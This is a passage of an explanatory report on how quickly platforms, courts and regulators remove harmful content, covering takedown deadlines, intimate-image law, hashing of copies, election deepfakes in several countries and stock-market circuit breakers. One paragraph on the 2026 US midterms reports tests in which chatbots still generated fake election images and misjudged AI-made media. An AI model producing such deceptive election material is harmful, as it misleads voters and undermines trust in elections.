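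The median removal in the ordinary period came 21 hours after posting. With Facebook's estimated half-life of 86 minutes, the formula predicts that a removal this late would prevent practically no engagement, compared with the estimate of 21%. Part of the gap comes from posts that Facebook removed early, and part from engagement that tails off more slowly than the formula assumes. The 21% may be too high, since a post could have stayed up for as much as a day after the researchers last saw it. It may also be too low, because the researchers could not see posts that Facebook removed within hours, before the daily collection reached them, and those removals prevent the most engagement.

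Only 61 of the 3,843 posts removed in the ordinary period were viral, but they accounted for 45% of the engagement. Removing a viral post prevented about 7,300 engagements on average, compared with 151 for an ordinary one. Yet the viral posts stayed up slightly longer. A platform with limited staff would prevent more harm by reviewing fast-spreading posts first than by meeting the same deadline for every post.

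Edelson, Kovba and colleagues (2025) later studied news pages in English, Ukrainian and Russian, and found in *Measurement and Metrics for Content Moderation* that removals prevented 24–30% of predicted engagement. According to Northeastern University (2025), most of the removed posts were spam, so the figure describes everyday moderation better than emergency response. Edelson concluded that moderation has to run at the same speed as the recommendation algorithm. A platform can get closer to that by slowing the algorithm as well as speeding up moderators, and Goldstein and colleagues recommended research on slowing the spread.

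### When the clock starts

| Law | Deadline | Clock starts when | Applies since |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU terrorist content regulation | 1 hour | The platform receives an authority's removal order | June 2022 |
| India's amended IT rules | 3 hours (previously 36) | The platform receives a court order or government notice | February 2026 |
| US TAKE IT DOWN Act | 48 hours | The platform receives a valid request from the person shown, or someone acting for them | May 2026 |
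| EU Digital Services Act | No fixed number of hours | The platform learns of the illegal content | February 2024 for most platforms |

India and Brazil also set takedown deadlines for election campaigns. The 72-hour notice that X received over its chatbot Grok concerned the product itself rather than a particular post.

The shortest deadlines in the table start only after an official has found the content and written an order. By the end of 2023, EU authorities had issued at least 349 removal orders under the terrorist content regulation, a tiny number compared with what platforms remove on their own. The American deadline doesn't depend on an official, but the victim has to find the image.

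A takedown deadline that runs from notice cannot shorten the time before anyone detects or reports the content. In *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure*, Truong, Kim and colleagues (2025) used the DSA Transparency Database, where platforms record each moderation decision, to study 2024 decisions that platforms had labelled as concerning illegal content. The expected time from posting to removal was 6 days on TikTok, 31 on Facebook, 87 on Instagram, 136 on Snapchat and 286 on YouTube. Yet most platforms reported a median of under 24 hours from notice to action that year. Truong and colleagues infer that much of the delay comes before anyone detects or reports the content.

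They then simulated the spread of illegal posts among about 10,000 accounts. Removing posts in less than nine hours on average reduced the amount of illegal content and the number of people who saw it by at least 95%. An average delay of one day cut views and reach by about 60%, and a delay of more than 46 days made almost no difference. These results are more favourable than the formula's, partly because an average of one day includes many posts that the platform removes within hours. Another reason is that removing a post in the simulation also deletes every reshare.

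The database has weaknesses. Platforms attribute over 99% of their decisions to their own terms of service and don't say whether the content was illegal, so the study covers a small and possibly unrepresentative sample. Over 90% of the YouTube cases concerned copyright. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (2026) found long interruptions and delays in several platforms' submissions in the second half of 2025. The database also doesn't record when a platform learned of the content. Truong and colleagues want platforms to add that date, which would let a regulator tell slow detection from slow compliance.

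### The 48-hour rule for intimate images

The only American deadline in the table applies just to intimate images, real or AI-made, published without the consent of the person shown. Congress's *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) requires platforms to remove such an image after a signed request that identifies it and states in good faith that the person did not consent. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, began enforcing the rule on 19 May 2026 and can seek penalties of $53,088 per violation, according to its *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026).

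The formula implies that 48 hours is far too long to prevent much viewing on X or Facebook, but views are a poor measure of this harm. Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* notes that victims fear the image will come up whenever someone, perhaps an employer or a new partner, searches for them online. A single view by the wrong person years later can do serious damage, so late removal still helps a lot. The formula suits harms that grow with each view, such as a false claim about where to vote.

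A legal duty can make a large difference to whether a platform acts at all. *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online* (Hindi, 2026) describes an audit in which researchers posted 50 AI-made nude images on X from their own accounts, then reported half under copyright law and half under X's own policy on non-consensual nudity. X removed all 25 images reported under copyright law within about a day, and none of the other 25 in three weeks. American copyright law sets no fixed number of hours for removal, but a platform that ignores a valid notice can lose its protection from lawsuits. The sample was small and came from one platform, but the difference is hard to explain by anything except the legal risk.

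The Act does not require platforms to publish how many requests they receive or how quickly they respond, and Techdirt asked them to add those numbers to their transparency reports. The FTC relies partly on victims to find out which platforms are late. Its *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (September 2026) asks people to report platforms that have not responded after 48 hours.

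*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) compares deepfake sections with other pornography sections on three forums after Congress passed the Act in spring 2025 and a major deepfake pornography site, MrDeepfakes, closed. Sharing of deepfakes and requests for them rose on all three forums. Platforms did not yet have to meet the 48-hour rule, and the closure and the new criminal penalties came too close together to separate their effects. The rise is consistent with users moving from the closed site to others, which a count of removals on any one platform would not show.

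### Removing too much

A platform risks a penalty if it misses the American deadline but has legal protection if it removes a lawful image in good faith. The Act gives the person who posted the image no right to object and sets no penalty for a false request. The law firm Latham & Watkins advises platforms to "err on the side of removing" deepfakes unless they are clearly lawful. In *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, Miers (2025) accepts that such images do serious harm but calls the Act "a weapon of mass censorship".

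Over-removal is hard to measure because researchers rarely see what platforms have deleted. The Future of Free Speech project collected comments on Facebook and YouTube pages in Germany, France and Sweden over two weeks in 2023 and checked which ones disappeared. Between 87.5% and 99.7% of those that disappeared were legal, depending on the country and platform. Germany, which then required platforms to remove obviously illegal content within 24 hours, had the highest shares, at 98.9% on YouTube and 99.7% on Facebook, compared with 94.6% on both in Sweden.

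Critics of deadlines would expect that pattern, but it is weak evidence for their view. Users delete their own comments, and platforms may remove legal ones under their own rules. In Germany, 0.6% of Facebook comments disappeared, about the same share as in Sweden and half the share in France, where no such deadline applied.

France's Loi Avia would have given platforms 24 hours to remove obviously illegal content, but the Constitutional Council struck it down in 2020. As Truong and colleagues explain, the Council reasoned that it is often not obvious whether a post is illegal, and that the deadline left platforms no time to wait for a judge to rule.

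Truong and colleagues suggest that platforms remove only the obvious cases at once and show doubtful posts to fewer people while reviewing them. A regulator could set deadlines to match, giving platforms an hour or so to limit a post's spread and a day or more to decide whether to remove it. A post limited by mistake would still lose some readers, possibly most of them if it was about that day's news, but the platform could at least lift the limit.

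### Copies

People can upload a removed file again, and each copy can reach a new audience. Platforms catch copies with hashes, which are short fingerprints that software computes from files. When a moderator removes an image, the platform stores its hash and blocks any new upload that matches, before anyone sees or reports it. An ordinary hash changes completely if a single pixel changes, so platforms also use perceptual hashes, which stay similar when people crop or compress a picture. Looser matching catches more altered copies but also blocks more legitimate files.

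The TAKE IT DOWN Act requires a platform to make reasonable efforts to remove "known identical copies", but only on the platform that received the request. In letters to companies, the FTC has also asked them to share hashes of images of minors with the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, and hashes of images of adults with the non-profit StopNCII.org, The Record reports. One report from a victim could then protect against uploads on many platforms. But Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes* notes that a lot of this material circulates in private groups through disappearing messages. An abuser can also use an AI image generator to make a new picture, which will have a different hash.

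The 2019 attack in Christchurch, New Zealand, showed that copies of a video can spread widely even when a platform removes the original quickly. On 15 March a gunman murdered 51 people at two mosques and broadcast part of the attack on Facebook for 17 minutes. By Facebook's account, fewer than 200 people watched live, and the first user report came 12 minutes after the broadcast ended. Facebook removed the video, which by then had about 4,000 views, within minutes of a call from the police, which would have met even the EU's one-hour rule.

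But somebody had already posted a link to a copy on a file-sharing site. Over the next 24 hours Facebook removed about 1.5 million copies, blocking 1.2 million of them during upload. The other 300,000 got onto Facebook before they were removed. Users had edited the video or filmed it off a screen, and Facebook found more than 800 visibly different versions. Facebook blocked 80% of the copies it removed at upload, but it still let through about 75 copies for every view the original had received before it was taken down, and each copy could draw more viewers.

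The industry responded through the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube had founded in 2017 and which ran a shared database of hashes. After Christchurch, GIFCT adopted the Content Incident Protocol, a contingency rule written by companies rather than a regulator. The protocol applies when a video of a real attack, made by the attacker or an accomplice, is spreading online. Once GIFCT declares an incident, its members add hashes of the video and its variants to the database and keep one another informed until GIFCT declares the incident over.

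GIFCT first used the protocol on 9 October 2019, when a gunman attacked a synagogue in Halle, Germany, and streamed the attack on Twitch for 35 minutes. Five people watched live, and about 2,200 watched the recording in the 30 minutes before Twitch removed it. Members shared hashes of 36 distinct videos, far fewer than the 800 versions from Christchurch. The protocol may have limited the spread, but the Halle video also started with a smaller audience, and fewer people may have wanted to share it.

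In May 2022 a gunman who killed ten people at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York, also streamed his attack on Twitch. Twitch cut the broadcast less than two minutes after the shooting began, and GIFCT activated the protocol. A copy on the video site Streamable still drew more than three million views. People reached it through links on Facebook and Twitter, and a link contains no video for a platform to match against the database.

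## Removing election deepfakes before people vote

A deepfake (a realistic fake image, video or recording) can mislead voters in the last day or two of an election campaign, while officials are still finding out what it is.

### Slovakia, 2023

Slovakia voted on Saturday 30 September 2023. Two days earlier, a recording appeared in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss rigging the election with the journalist Monika Tódová. No such conversation took place. *Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax* (Kőváry Sólymos, 2023) traces how the fake spread on 28 September.

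| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| After 10:00 | Somebody creates the video file |
| 12:05 | Štefan Harabin, a former justice minister, forwards it on his Telegram channel |
| About 15:00 | Peter Marček, a former member of parliament, posts it on two Facebook accounts |
| 15:45 | Fact-checkers at the news agency AFP start work |
| About 16:00 | Police publish a warning about AI-made recordings |
| Just before 22:00 | AFP publishes its finding, and Facebook labels the video false the same day |

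Officials and platforms moved quickly by the usual standards. The media regulator alerted Facebook, YouTube and TikTok, which blocked or deleted copies of the video. But Telegram left it up, and Marček's post was still on Facebook in November, with its label. His posts drew about 50,000 views. AFP's fact-checker put the total at more than 100,000, plus 30,000 for one post on Instagram. AFP's finding came seven hours after Marček's posts. Graffius estimates that a Facebook post gets half its engagement in the first 86 minutes, which would leave only about 3% still to come after seven hours. Viral posts tend to last longer, but most of the audience probably never saw the label.

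Slovak law also made the fake harder to correct. It bans campaigning for 48 hours before a vote, and according to The Dial's *How to Deepfake an Election*, neither the media nor the government could publish specific statements about the recording during that time. Officials could refer to Šimečka only as the chairman of one of the parties. The people spreading the fake ignored the ban, so it mainly restrained those who wanted to correct it. An exemption for corrections of fabricated material would have had little downside, but parliament would have had to write it beforehand.

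Robert Fico's party, Smer, won 23% to 18%, although exit polls had put it behind. Some journalists called this the first election swung by deepfakes. De Nadal and Jančárik (2024) argue in *Beyond the deepfake hype* that this explanation is too simple. Fico's supporters distrusted pollsters and were less willing to answer them, which helps explain the exit polls. Pro-Russian disinformation had circulated in Slovakia for more than a decade, only 18% of Slovaks trusted their government, and more than half already believed stories about election manipulation.

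Tomáš Valášek, vice-president of Progressive Slovakia, doubted that the fake had worked, although his party had good reason to blame it. In a news report archived by the AI Incident Database, he said the party's analysis suggested that the party had done better than its rival among voters who decided in the last days. *The Mobilising Effect of AI-Generated Misinformation* argues instead that the recording brought out disenchanted voters for Fico, but describes its analysis as speculative.

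The size of the gap supports the sceptics. Smer finished about 148,000 votes ahead. To create that lead by itself, the recording would have had to move some 74,000 people from Šimečka's party to Smer. Even if every view counted on Facebook, Instagram and Harabin's channel came from a different person, that would be more than half of those viewers. Private messages and chain emails, which nobody could count, would add some viewers, but it is still hard to believe that the fake decided who came first. It may have cost Šimečka some votes.

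### New Hampshire, 2024

The New Hampshire robocalls went out just as close to a vote, but no silence rule stopped officials from contradicting them. The FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024) reconstructs the calls from emails and subpoenas. Steve Kramer, a political consultant who had worked for one of Biden's challengers, was behind the calls.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2024 | Kramer emails a script at 8:57 am and has the cloned voice by 10:13 am, for $150 |
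| 21 January | By 7:12 pm, a calling company has made 9,581 calls |
| 22 January | The woman whose phone number Kramer had faked complains at 9:11 am; the White House and the state attorney general tell the public that the message is fake |
| 23 January | Primary |
| 6 February | New Hampshire and the FCC send cease-and-desist demands |
| 8 February | The FCC rules that the robocall restrictions cover AI voices |
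| August | Lingo Telecom, which carried the calls, agrees to pay $1 million |
| 26 September | The FCC fines Kramer $6 million |
| 13 June 2025 | A jury acquits Kramer |
| 21 November 2025 | A federal court awards three voters $7,500 each |

Only the public statements came in time to protect anyone's vote. Kramer had ordered calls for a single evening, so they may have been over before the demands of 6 February. Lingo had already suspended service to the customer behind the calls after learning of the investigation, according to the New Hampshire Department of Justice. Biden won as a write-in candidate, but nobody measured how many people, if any, the calls kept at home.

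The FCC fined Kramer for faking the caller ID, which was illegal long before voice cloning, and cited the cloned voice only as further evidence that he meant to deceive. An ordinary spoofing case would have led to the same fine without the FCC's new declaratory ruling on AI voices, though the ruling may have deterred others.

The penalties on Kramer have achieved little so far. A jury found him not guilty of 11 felony counts of voter suppression and 11 counts of impersonating a candidate, according to NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025). He admitted making the calls but told jurors he wanted to warn the country about AI. His lawyers also argued that the state's voter suppression law didn't apply because the national Democratic Party had disowned the primary, making it only a straw poll. The federal court made its award by default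 after he failed to appear. Kramer has refused to pay either the award or the FCC's fine, Insurance Journal (2025) reported, though the judge also banned him from repeating the conduct anywhere in the country. Lingo agreed to pay $1 million. Regulators can probably deter such calls more effectively by punishing carriers, which have businesses to protect, than by punishing the people who write the scripts.

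### India and Brazil: instructions written during the campaign

India's 2024 general election ran in seven phases from 19 April to 1 June, which gave officials time to respond between one phase and the next. On 6 May, the day before the third phase, the Election Commission told political parties to remove deepfakes and other false content within three hours of learning about it.

A three-hour deadline is short enough to prevent a good deal of harm on slower platforms. But the instruction applied to parties, not to platforms, so it did not cover the supporters and anonymous accounts that a party can use to distance itself from a fake. The three hours began when someone brought a post to the party's notice. Outsiders could rarely see when that happened, so compliance would have been hard to check even if the Commission had tried.

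Two months earlier, India's IT ministry had tried a much broader measure. On 1 March, days after Google's chatbot Gemini gave an answer about Prime Minister Modi that angered ministers, it issued an advisory telling platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering "under-tested" or unreliable AI models to Indian users. The advisory did not define those terms or explain how to apply, and lawyers questioned whether the ministry had the power to require permission. Start-ups protested, and on 4 March the minister said the requirement was meant for large platforms. On 15 March, the day before the Commission announced the election dates, the ministry replaced the advisory with one that dropped the permission requirement and asked for labels instead.

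A normal consultation would have exposed these problems within days of publishing a draft. The ministry found them only after it had issued the rule, and it lost two weeks to the reversal, during which companies could reasonably wait to see what it would finally ask for. The ministry could have asked on 1 March for the labelling requirement it eventually kept.

Brazil's electoral court, the TSE, acted even later in a campaign but did not back down. On 20 October 2022, ten days before the presidential run-off, it required platforms to remove false content within two hours of an order, or one hour around polling day. Fines started at 100,000 reais (about $19,000) an hour. The court's president could also extend an order to identical copies without waiting for a new complaint, which addressed re-uploads more directly than most laws do.

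The attorney general challenged the resolution, and within the week the Supreme Court refused to suspend it. Alexandre de Moraes, who ran the electoral court (TSE), also sat on the Supreme Court. Critics objected that the resolution let one judge remove political speech nationwide without a request from anyone. The TSE's measure lasted and the Indian ministry's didn't, and speed alone doesn't explain the difference. Unlike the ministry, the TSE had a recognised power over elections, and platforms could follow its order without guessing what it meant.

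### South Korea and Brazil: bans written beforehand

If a ban is adopted before the campaign, officials don't have to argue over whether they have the legal power to act. South Korea's parliament passed such a ban in December 2023. It forbids realistic deepfakes, even labeled ones, in election campaigning during the 90 days before a vote, and offenders face up to seven years in prison. The National Election Commission can ask platforms to delete offending posts.

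The Commission dealt with 388 cases in the general election of April 2024 and more than 10,000 in the presidential election of June 2025. This increase, at least 25-fold, doesn't show whether the ban works, because AI tools had become cheaper, a presidential race attracts more attention, and officials had another year of practice at finding violations. The counts measure the Commission's workload, but not how many people saw the posts before deletion or how many deepfakes the threat of prison prevented.

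Brazil's court followed in February 2024 with a ban on deepfakes that help or harm a candidate, even if the person shown consented. A candidate who breaks the ban can lose the right to run or, after winning, lose office. These penalties are much heavier than a fine, and they fall on the person who gains from the fake.

The October 2026 election, in which President Lula faced Flávio Bolsonaro in the run-off, was the first presidential election held under the ban. On 1 September, about a month before the first round and two and a half years after the ban took effect, the court was still considering what it covered. More than 50 cases depended on the answer, ranging from videos that faked political endorsements to opinion polls that never took place, according to Jornal de Brasília's *TSE julga proibição de deepfakes e pode impactar mais de 50 ações* (2026).

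Sputnik Brasil's *TSE amplia remoções de conteúdos por desinformação e uso de IA* (2026) reported that by mid-September the court had ordered the removal of more than 40 items, some for misuse of AI and others for unproven accusations or breaches of advertising rules. The number is only a rough guide, because Sputnik is a Russian state outlet and was relaying Brazilian press reports. On 22 October, late in the run-off, Meio News' *TSE bate recorde com 804 ações na reta final do 2º turno* (2026) counted a record 804 actions at the court. Not all of them concerned AI, but the report named deepfakes and the campaigns' WhatsApp channels as particular difficulties.

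One of these cases tested whether a court can supervise a whole platform during a campaign. A party coalition accused Facebook of showing its posts to fewer people and neglecting its duties on fake accounts, AI labels and advertisements. The court gave Facebook 17 instructions to carry out by the end of the run-off and set a daily fine for failing to comply. In his opinion in TSE's *Representação nº 0602746-69.2026.6.00.0000* (2026), Justice Marco Aurélio Bellizze found that Facebook had complied only partially and late, and upheld part of the complaint. He also held that the case could continue after the vote, since otherwise a platform could escape a ruling by delaying until the election was over.

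The court hears such cases by a summary procedure that leaves no room for expert examination, so a party has to bring its proof already prepared. The court can therefore rule quickly on a single fake video, but the procedure is poorly suited to finding out whether an algorithm has favoured one side, which would take months and access to Facebook's data.

Some Brazilians worry about the opposite problem, that platforms will remove too much. *Portaria do TSE pode incentivar remoção preventiva de conteúdos* (Rechmann and Ramalho, 2026) reports criticism that a new ordinance from the court would push platforms to delete election posts preemptively to look efficient. The published figures can't settle the matter because they count only what the court ordered removed, not what platforms removed on their own.

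### California and the free-speech objection

California passed two laws against election deepfakes, and federal courts have struck down both. Governor Gavin Newsom signed them on 17 September 2024, seven weeks before the presidential election. AB 2655 required large platforms to take down deepfakes of candidates near an election after users reported them. AB 2839 targeted people who distribute the fakes. It covered the 120 days before a vote and, in some cases, 60 days after, and took effect at once, according to Ballotpedia's *AI deepfake policy in California*. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody advertisement with a clone of Kamala Harris's voice, sued the same day. Judge John Mendez suspended AB 2839 on 2 October, after it had been in force for 15 days.

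Mendez struck down AB 2655 first, in August 2025, finding that it conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post. The ruling did not rest on free-speech grounds (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025)). On that reasoning, no state can impose a takedown deadline for election deepfakes, however carefully it defines them, but Congress can, as it did for intimate images.

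Later that month, Mendez struck down AB 2839 under the First Amendment. His opinion, *Kohls v. Bonta* (Eastern District of California, 2025), sets out the free-speech objection in full. Political speech in a campaign has the strongest protection American law offers, and the Supreme Court has held that even deliberate lies are not automatically unprotected. AB 2839 punished deceptive media that might harm a candidate but not deceptive media that might help one, which is viewpoint discrimination. It required only that harm be "reasonably likely", a lower bar than for defamation or fraud. Anyone who received the material could seek damages, even from someone who had only reposted it. A well-funded campaign could therefore sue many of its critics just before a vote. Satirists were exempt only if they attached a disclaimer in a prescribed format, which can spoil the satire.

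The objection applies even to honest judges and officials. They have to decide in hours whether a clip is a lie, an exaggeration or a joke, and either answer will make one side of the election furious. If they wrongly order a clip removed, the speaker can't get back the lost days of the campaign.

California's reply also relies on timing. A voter who stays home because of a fake cannot cast that vote after a defamation trial, and a candidate who wins damages two years later has still lost the election. The state's expert testified that deepfakes are "sticky" and spread too fast for governments to counteract. The state argued that its law covered only media that a reasonable person would take for an authentic record, which excluded obvious cartoons and written insults, and that labelled parody remained legal. On this view, the law removes forged evidence but still lets people make the same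 accusation in their own words.

Mendez accepted that protecting elections from deepfakes is a compelling interest, and cited the Biden robocalls. But the state also had to show that less restrictive measures would fail. The plaintiffs' expert pointed to the chatbot Grok and to Community Notes, which lets users of X attach corrections to posts. Mendez found that California had offered no substantial evidence that such tools would be inadequate.

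That seems to overestimate the tools. Pfeffer and colleagues found that a typical tweet gets half of its first-day views within about 80 minutes, and AFP's professionals needed six hours for the Slovak recording. Mendez is more convincing on the breadth of the law. A state worried about a forged clip two days before a vote does not need a 120-day window or a right for every viewer to claim damages.

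He suggested narrower versions. One would cover only demonstrably false statements about when, where or how to vote, and another would allow only candidates who had actually been harmed to sue. The first might well have covered the New Hampshire calls, which implied that voting in January would use up a November vote, but not the Slovak recording. Under the second, Šimečka could have sued, but hardly within the two days he had. So the version most likely to survive in an American court would protect voters from false statements about voting procedure and leave candidates to defend themselves. California appealed in September 2025, and both sides had filed their main briefs by March 2026, according to *Kohls v. Bonta*, published by Kohls's lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute.

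### The American midterms of 2026

The United States therefore went into the elections of 3 November 2026 with no federal rule on AI in campaigning. By October, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had identified 220 AI-made ads. More than $137 million had been spent on them, compared with $50,000 in the whole 2024 cycle (Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections* (2026)). The project says its total is almost certainly too low because AI is hard to detect. Most of the ads came from Republican campaigns and put Democratic opponents in invented scenes, according to Walker's *More Than $137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Political Ads* (2026). One showed the Democratic Senate candidate Abdul El-Sayed laughing at cards that read "Celebrate 9/11".

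These advertisements are mostly professional campaign material rather than anonymous clips, with an average of more than $600,000 behind each. The sponsor of a paid political advertisement generally has to identify itself, so investigators would not need the two weeks they spent tracing the New Hampshire calls. But federal law forbids broadcasters to censor advertisements placed by candidates, which means a station could not remove a deceptive one. A disclosure rule would suit these advertisements better than a takedown deadline, and much of the content carried no disclosure.

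AI companies can also intervene earlier by refusing to make deepfakes. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes tests by the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, between February and August and again in October. Chatbots consistently pushed back against election conspiracy theories in conversation. But in the October tests they still created fake election images, and most could not recognise AI-made images, audio or video, even their own. A voter who asks a chatbot whether a clip is real may therefore get a wrong answer, which casts doubt on Grok as a fact-checker. Ahmed also reports that OpenAI stopped Iranian operatives who had used ChatGPT to write almost 100 fabricated news stories under the names of seven invented reporters. Legitimate outlets had already published some of the stories.

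Ten days before the vote, Dale Leal (2026) wrote in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* that the ads' effect on the election was yet to be seen. That effect will be hard to measure because campaigns buy ads where races are close, so a simple comparison of places with and without AI ads would confuse the effect of the ads with the closeness of the race.

### Canada's public warning protocol

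Officials who can't remove a fake can still tell voters about it, and Canada decided in advance who would do so. Under its Critical Election Incident Public Protocol, adopted in 2019, five senior civil servants watch for interference during federal campaigns: the clerk of the Privy Council (who heads the civil service), the national security and intelligence adviser, and the deputy ministers of justice, public safety and foreign affairs. If they decide by consensus that an incident, or several together, threatens Canada's ability to hold a free and fair election, they inform the party leaders and the election agency, and then the public.

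The protocol keeps the decision away from ministers, who are usually candidates. It has been in force for three elections, and the panel has never announced that an incident met the threshold.

- **2019:** The panel saw nothing that it judged serious enough.
- **2021:** False claims spread on the Chinese-language app WeChat about Kenny Chiu, a Conservative member of parliament who had proposed a register of foreign agents. Chiu lost his seat. The panel stayed silent, and leaks about Chinese interference caused a scandal more than a year later. A public inquiry under Justice Marie-Josée Hogue found in 2024 that interference may have affected the result in a few districts but not which party formed the government.
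- **2025:** Officials from a separate intelligence task force gave regular press briefings during the campaign. They described WeChat posts about Prime Minister Mark Carney from an account linked to the Chinese state, and an online operation against Joe Tay, a Conservative candidate. The panel again made no announcement of its own.

The silence in 2021 suggests that the threshold is too high, or at least too focused on the national election. A lie that decides one district out of 338 can be serious for the people who live there and still leave the country's election free and fair. Lowering the threshold is also risky, because a warning from the government's top officials could reach far more people than the original lie and might look like an attempt to help one party. The weekly briefings in 2025 were a sensible way to avoid these risks, because officials can mention a small operation in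 a routine briefing without implying that the election is in danger.

A single national threshold also works badly for deepfakes. *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (2025) found that most of them reached small audiences, came from accounts with few followers and had little effect on online attention. According to the study, the danger comes from the occasional targeted fake that people take for authentic evidence. An official who looked at the total volume of fakes would have seen little reason to warn anyone, and would need a separate way to notice a dangerous one.

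### Romania and annulment

If a campaign has already done its damage, a court can cancel the vote. Romania's Constitutional Court did so in December 2024.

Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate whom most polls had put in single digits, came first in the opening round of Romania's presidential election on 24 November, with about 23%. The Constitutional Court ordered a recount and confirmed the result on 2 December. Two days later the government published intelligence documents describing cyberattacks on election systems, coordinated TikTok accounts, and paid influencers who had promoted Georgescu without disclosing it. On 6 December, two days before the run-off and after Romanians abroad had started voting, the court annulled the whole election.

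Deepfakes were not the main complaint, but the case shows which remedy remains when nobody has acted in time. Annulment is the only remedy in this group that can undo an effect on votes already cast. It also discarded more than nine million ballots, most of them cast by people no fake account had deceived. The court cancelled the result four days after confirming it, relying on evidence that the intelligence services had summarised and the public could not check. The Venice Commission, which advises European states on constitutional law, concluded in January 2025 that courts should annul elections only in exceptional circumstances and should not rely on classified intelligence alone.

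The measure succeeded by the court's standard, because Romania held a new election in May 2025. Officials had barred Georgescu from running. George Simion, another nationalist, won the first round with about 41%, far more than Georgescu had received, but lost the run-off to Nicușor Dan, the mayor of Bucharest. Simion's score makes it hard to believe that TikTok accounts alone had created Georgescu's support, though the annulment may have driven angry voters to Simion. Because the second election had different candidates and followed five more months of campaigning, it can't show how the first would have gone without the interference.

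Never annulling elections encourages hostile governments to interfere in the last week of a campaign, but annulling them readily lets those governments try to get a candidate disqualified by interfering clumsily on the candidate's behalf.

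## Halting a market that is falling too fast

Romania's court annulled an election 12 days after the vote, but share prices can fall by 5% in less than five minutes, which leaves officials no time to draft an order. Stock exchanges therefore use circuit breakers, which are rules written in advance that computers apply. Exchanges have paused trading in individual shares thousands of times, so researchers can compare similar price falls with and without a pause, which few takedown orders allow.

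### How the American rules work

The market-wide circuit breaker is based on the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies. Every second, software compares the index with the previous day's close.

| Fall since previous close | Before 3:25 pm | From 3:25 pm |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 13% | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 20% | Trading ends for the day | Trading ends for the day |

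Each of the 15-minute halts can happen only once a day, according to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which the exchanges wrote with advisers from trading and investment firms. A halt covers all shares and share options on every US exchange. When it ends, each share's home exchange holds an auction that matches the waiting orders at a single price, and normal trading resumes.

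Individual shares have their own rule, called limit up-limit down, which *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015* (Gerig and Murphy, 2016) explains. For example, if a large company's share has traded at an average of $100 over the last five minutes and its band is 5%, the band runs from $95 to $105.

1. Nobody may trade the share below $95 or above $105.
2. A wave of selling uses up every buy order above $95, and sellers are left offering shares at $95. The share is now in a "limit state".
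3. Trading can continue inside the band for 15 seconds. If buyers take everything on offer at $95, or the sellers cancel, the limit state ends and nothing else happens.
4. If sellers are still offering shares at $95 after 15 seconds, trading in the share stops on every US venue for at least five minutes.

The band moves with the price. If the five-minute average falls to $98, the limits become $93.10 and $102.90. A share can therefore lose a third of its value over a morning without a pause if it falls slowly enough. The market-wide breaker restricts the size of a fall rather than its speed.

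The 5% band applies to the largest shares and the more heavily traded exchange-traded funds, and most other shares have a 10% band. The bands originally doubled around the opening and the close, when prices are more volatile, but the exchanges ended the doubling for some shares in February 2020.

### The flash crash of 2010

The exchanges adopted limit up-limit down because of the flash crash of 6 May 2010. The market-wide breaker did not halt trading that day because it then required a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index of 30 large companies, and the Dow fell about 9%. Even a 10% fall would not have stopped trading, because the rule ignored falls of that size after 2:30 pm and the crash began at 2:32.

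The SEC and the CFTC, which regulates futures, reconstructed the crash in a joint report. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprints an edited summary. Markets were already nervous about Greek government debt when a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth $4.1 billion. Its program was set to account for 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the first contracts and then began passing them back and forth. In one 14-second stretch they traded over 27,000 contracts but ended with only about 200 more than they started with. This trading raised the volume, so the program sold faster. It sold all 75,000 contracts in 20 minutes, whereas the company had once taken more than five hours to sell that many.

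By 2:45:28, less than 1% of the morning's buy orders remained in the E-Mini. The exchange paused trading for five seconds at that moment, and the futures soon began to recover.

Individual shares did not recover with them. Many trading firms had programmed their systems to stop trading when prices moved too far, so that staff could check whether the data were wrong. Each firm had good reason to do this, but when many of them stopped at about 2:45, the market lost a large share of its buyers, and nothing stopped the sellers. Some sell orders then matched "stub quotes", placeholders that dealers post at absurd prices because they have to quote something. Some shares traded for a penny, and others for $100,000.

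The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) slowed trading in some shares, but orders went to other venues. According to CME Group, which runs the exchange where E-Mini futures trade, shares in the consultancy Accenture traded at one cent at 2:47:54, more than two minutes after the futures restarted. CME has an interest in praising its own mechanism, but the times support its point that a pause on one venue does little if the same share trades on a dozen others.

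By 3 pm most prices were back to normal. The exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those of 2:40. The SEC explained a few days later that exchange officials had settled on the 60% cut-off as the markets closed. Under this ad hoc rule, an investor who sold a $100 share for $39 got it back, but one who sold for $41 did not. Trading firms told investigators that uncertainty about cancellations had made them less willing to trade during the crash. If a firm bought a collapsing share and resold it, the exchange might cancel the purchase but not the sale.

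### A new rule in five weeks

On 10 June 2010, 35 days after the crash, the SEC approved a pilot rule that the exchanges had prepared with its staff. If an S&P 500 stock moved by 10% within five minutes, trading in it stopped everywhere for five minutes. In September the SEC extended the pilot to the 1,000 or so largest companies and certain funds. The pilot was due to expire on 10 December.

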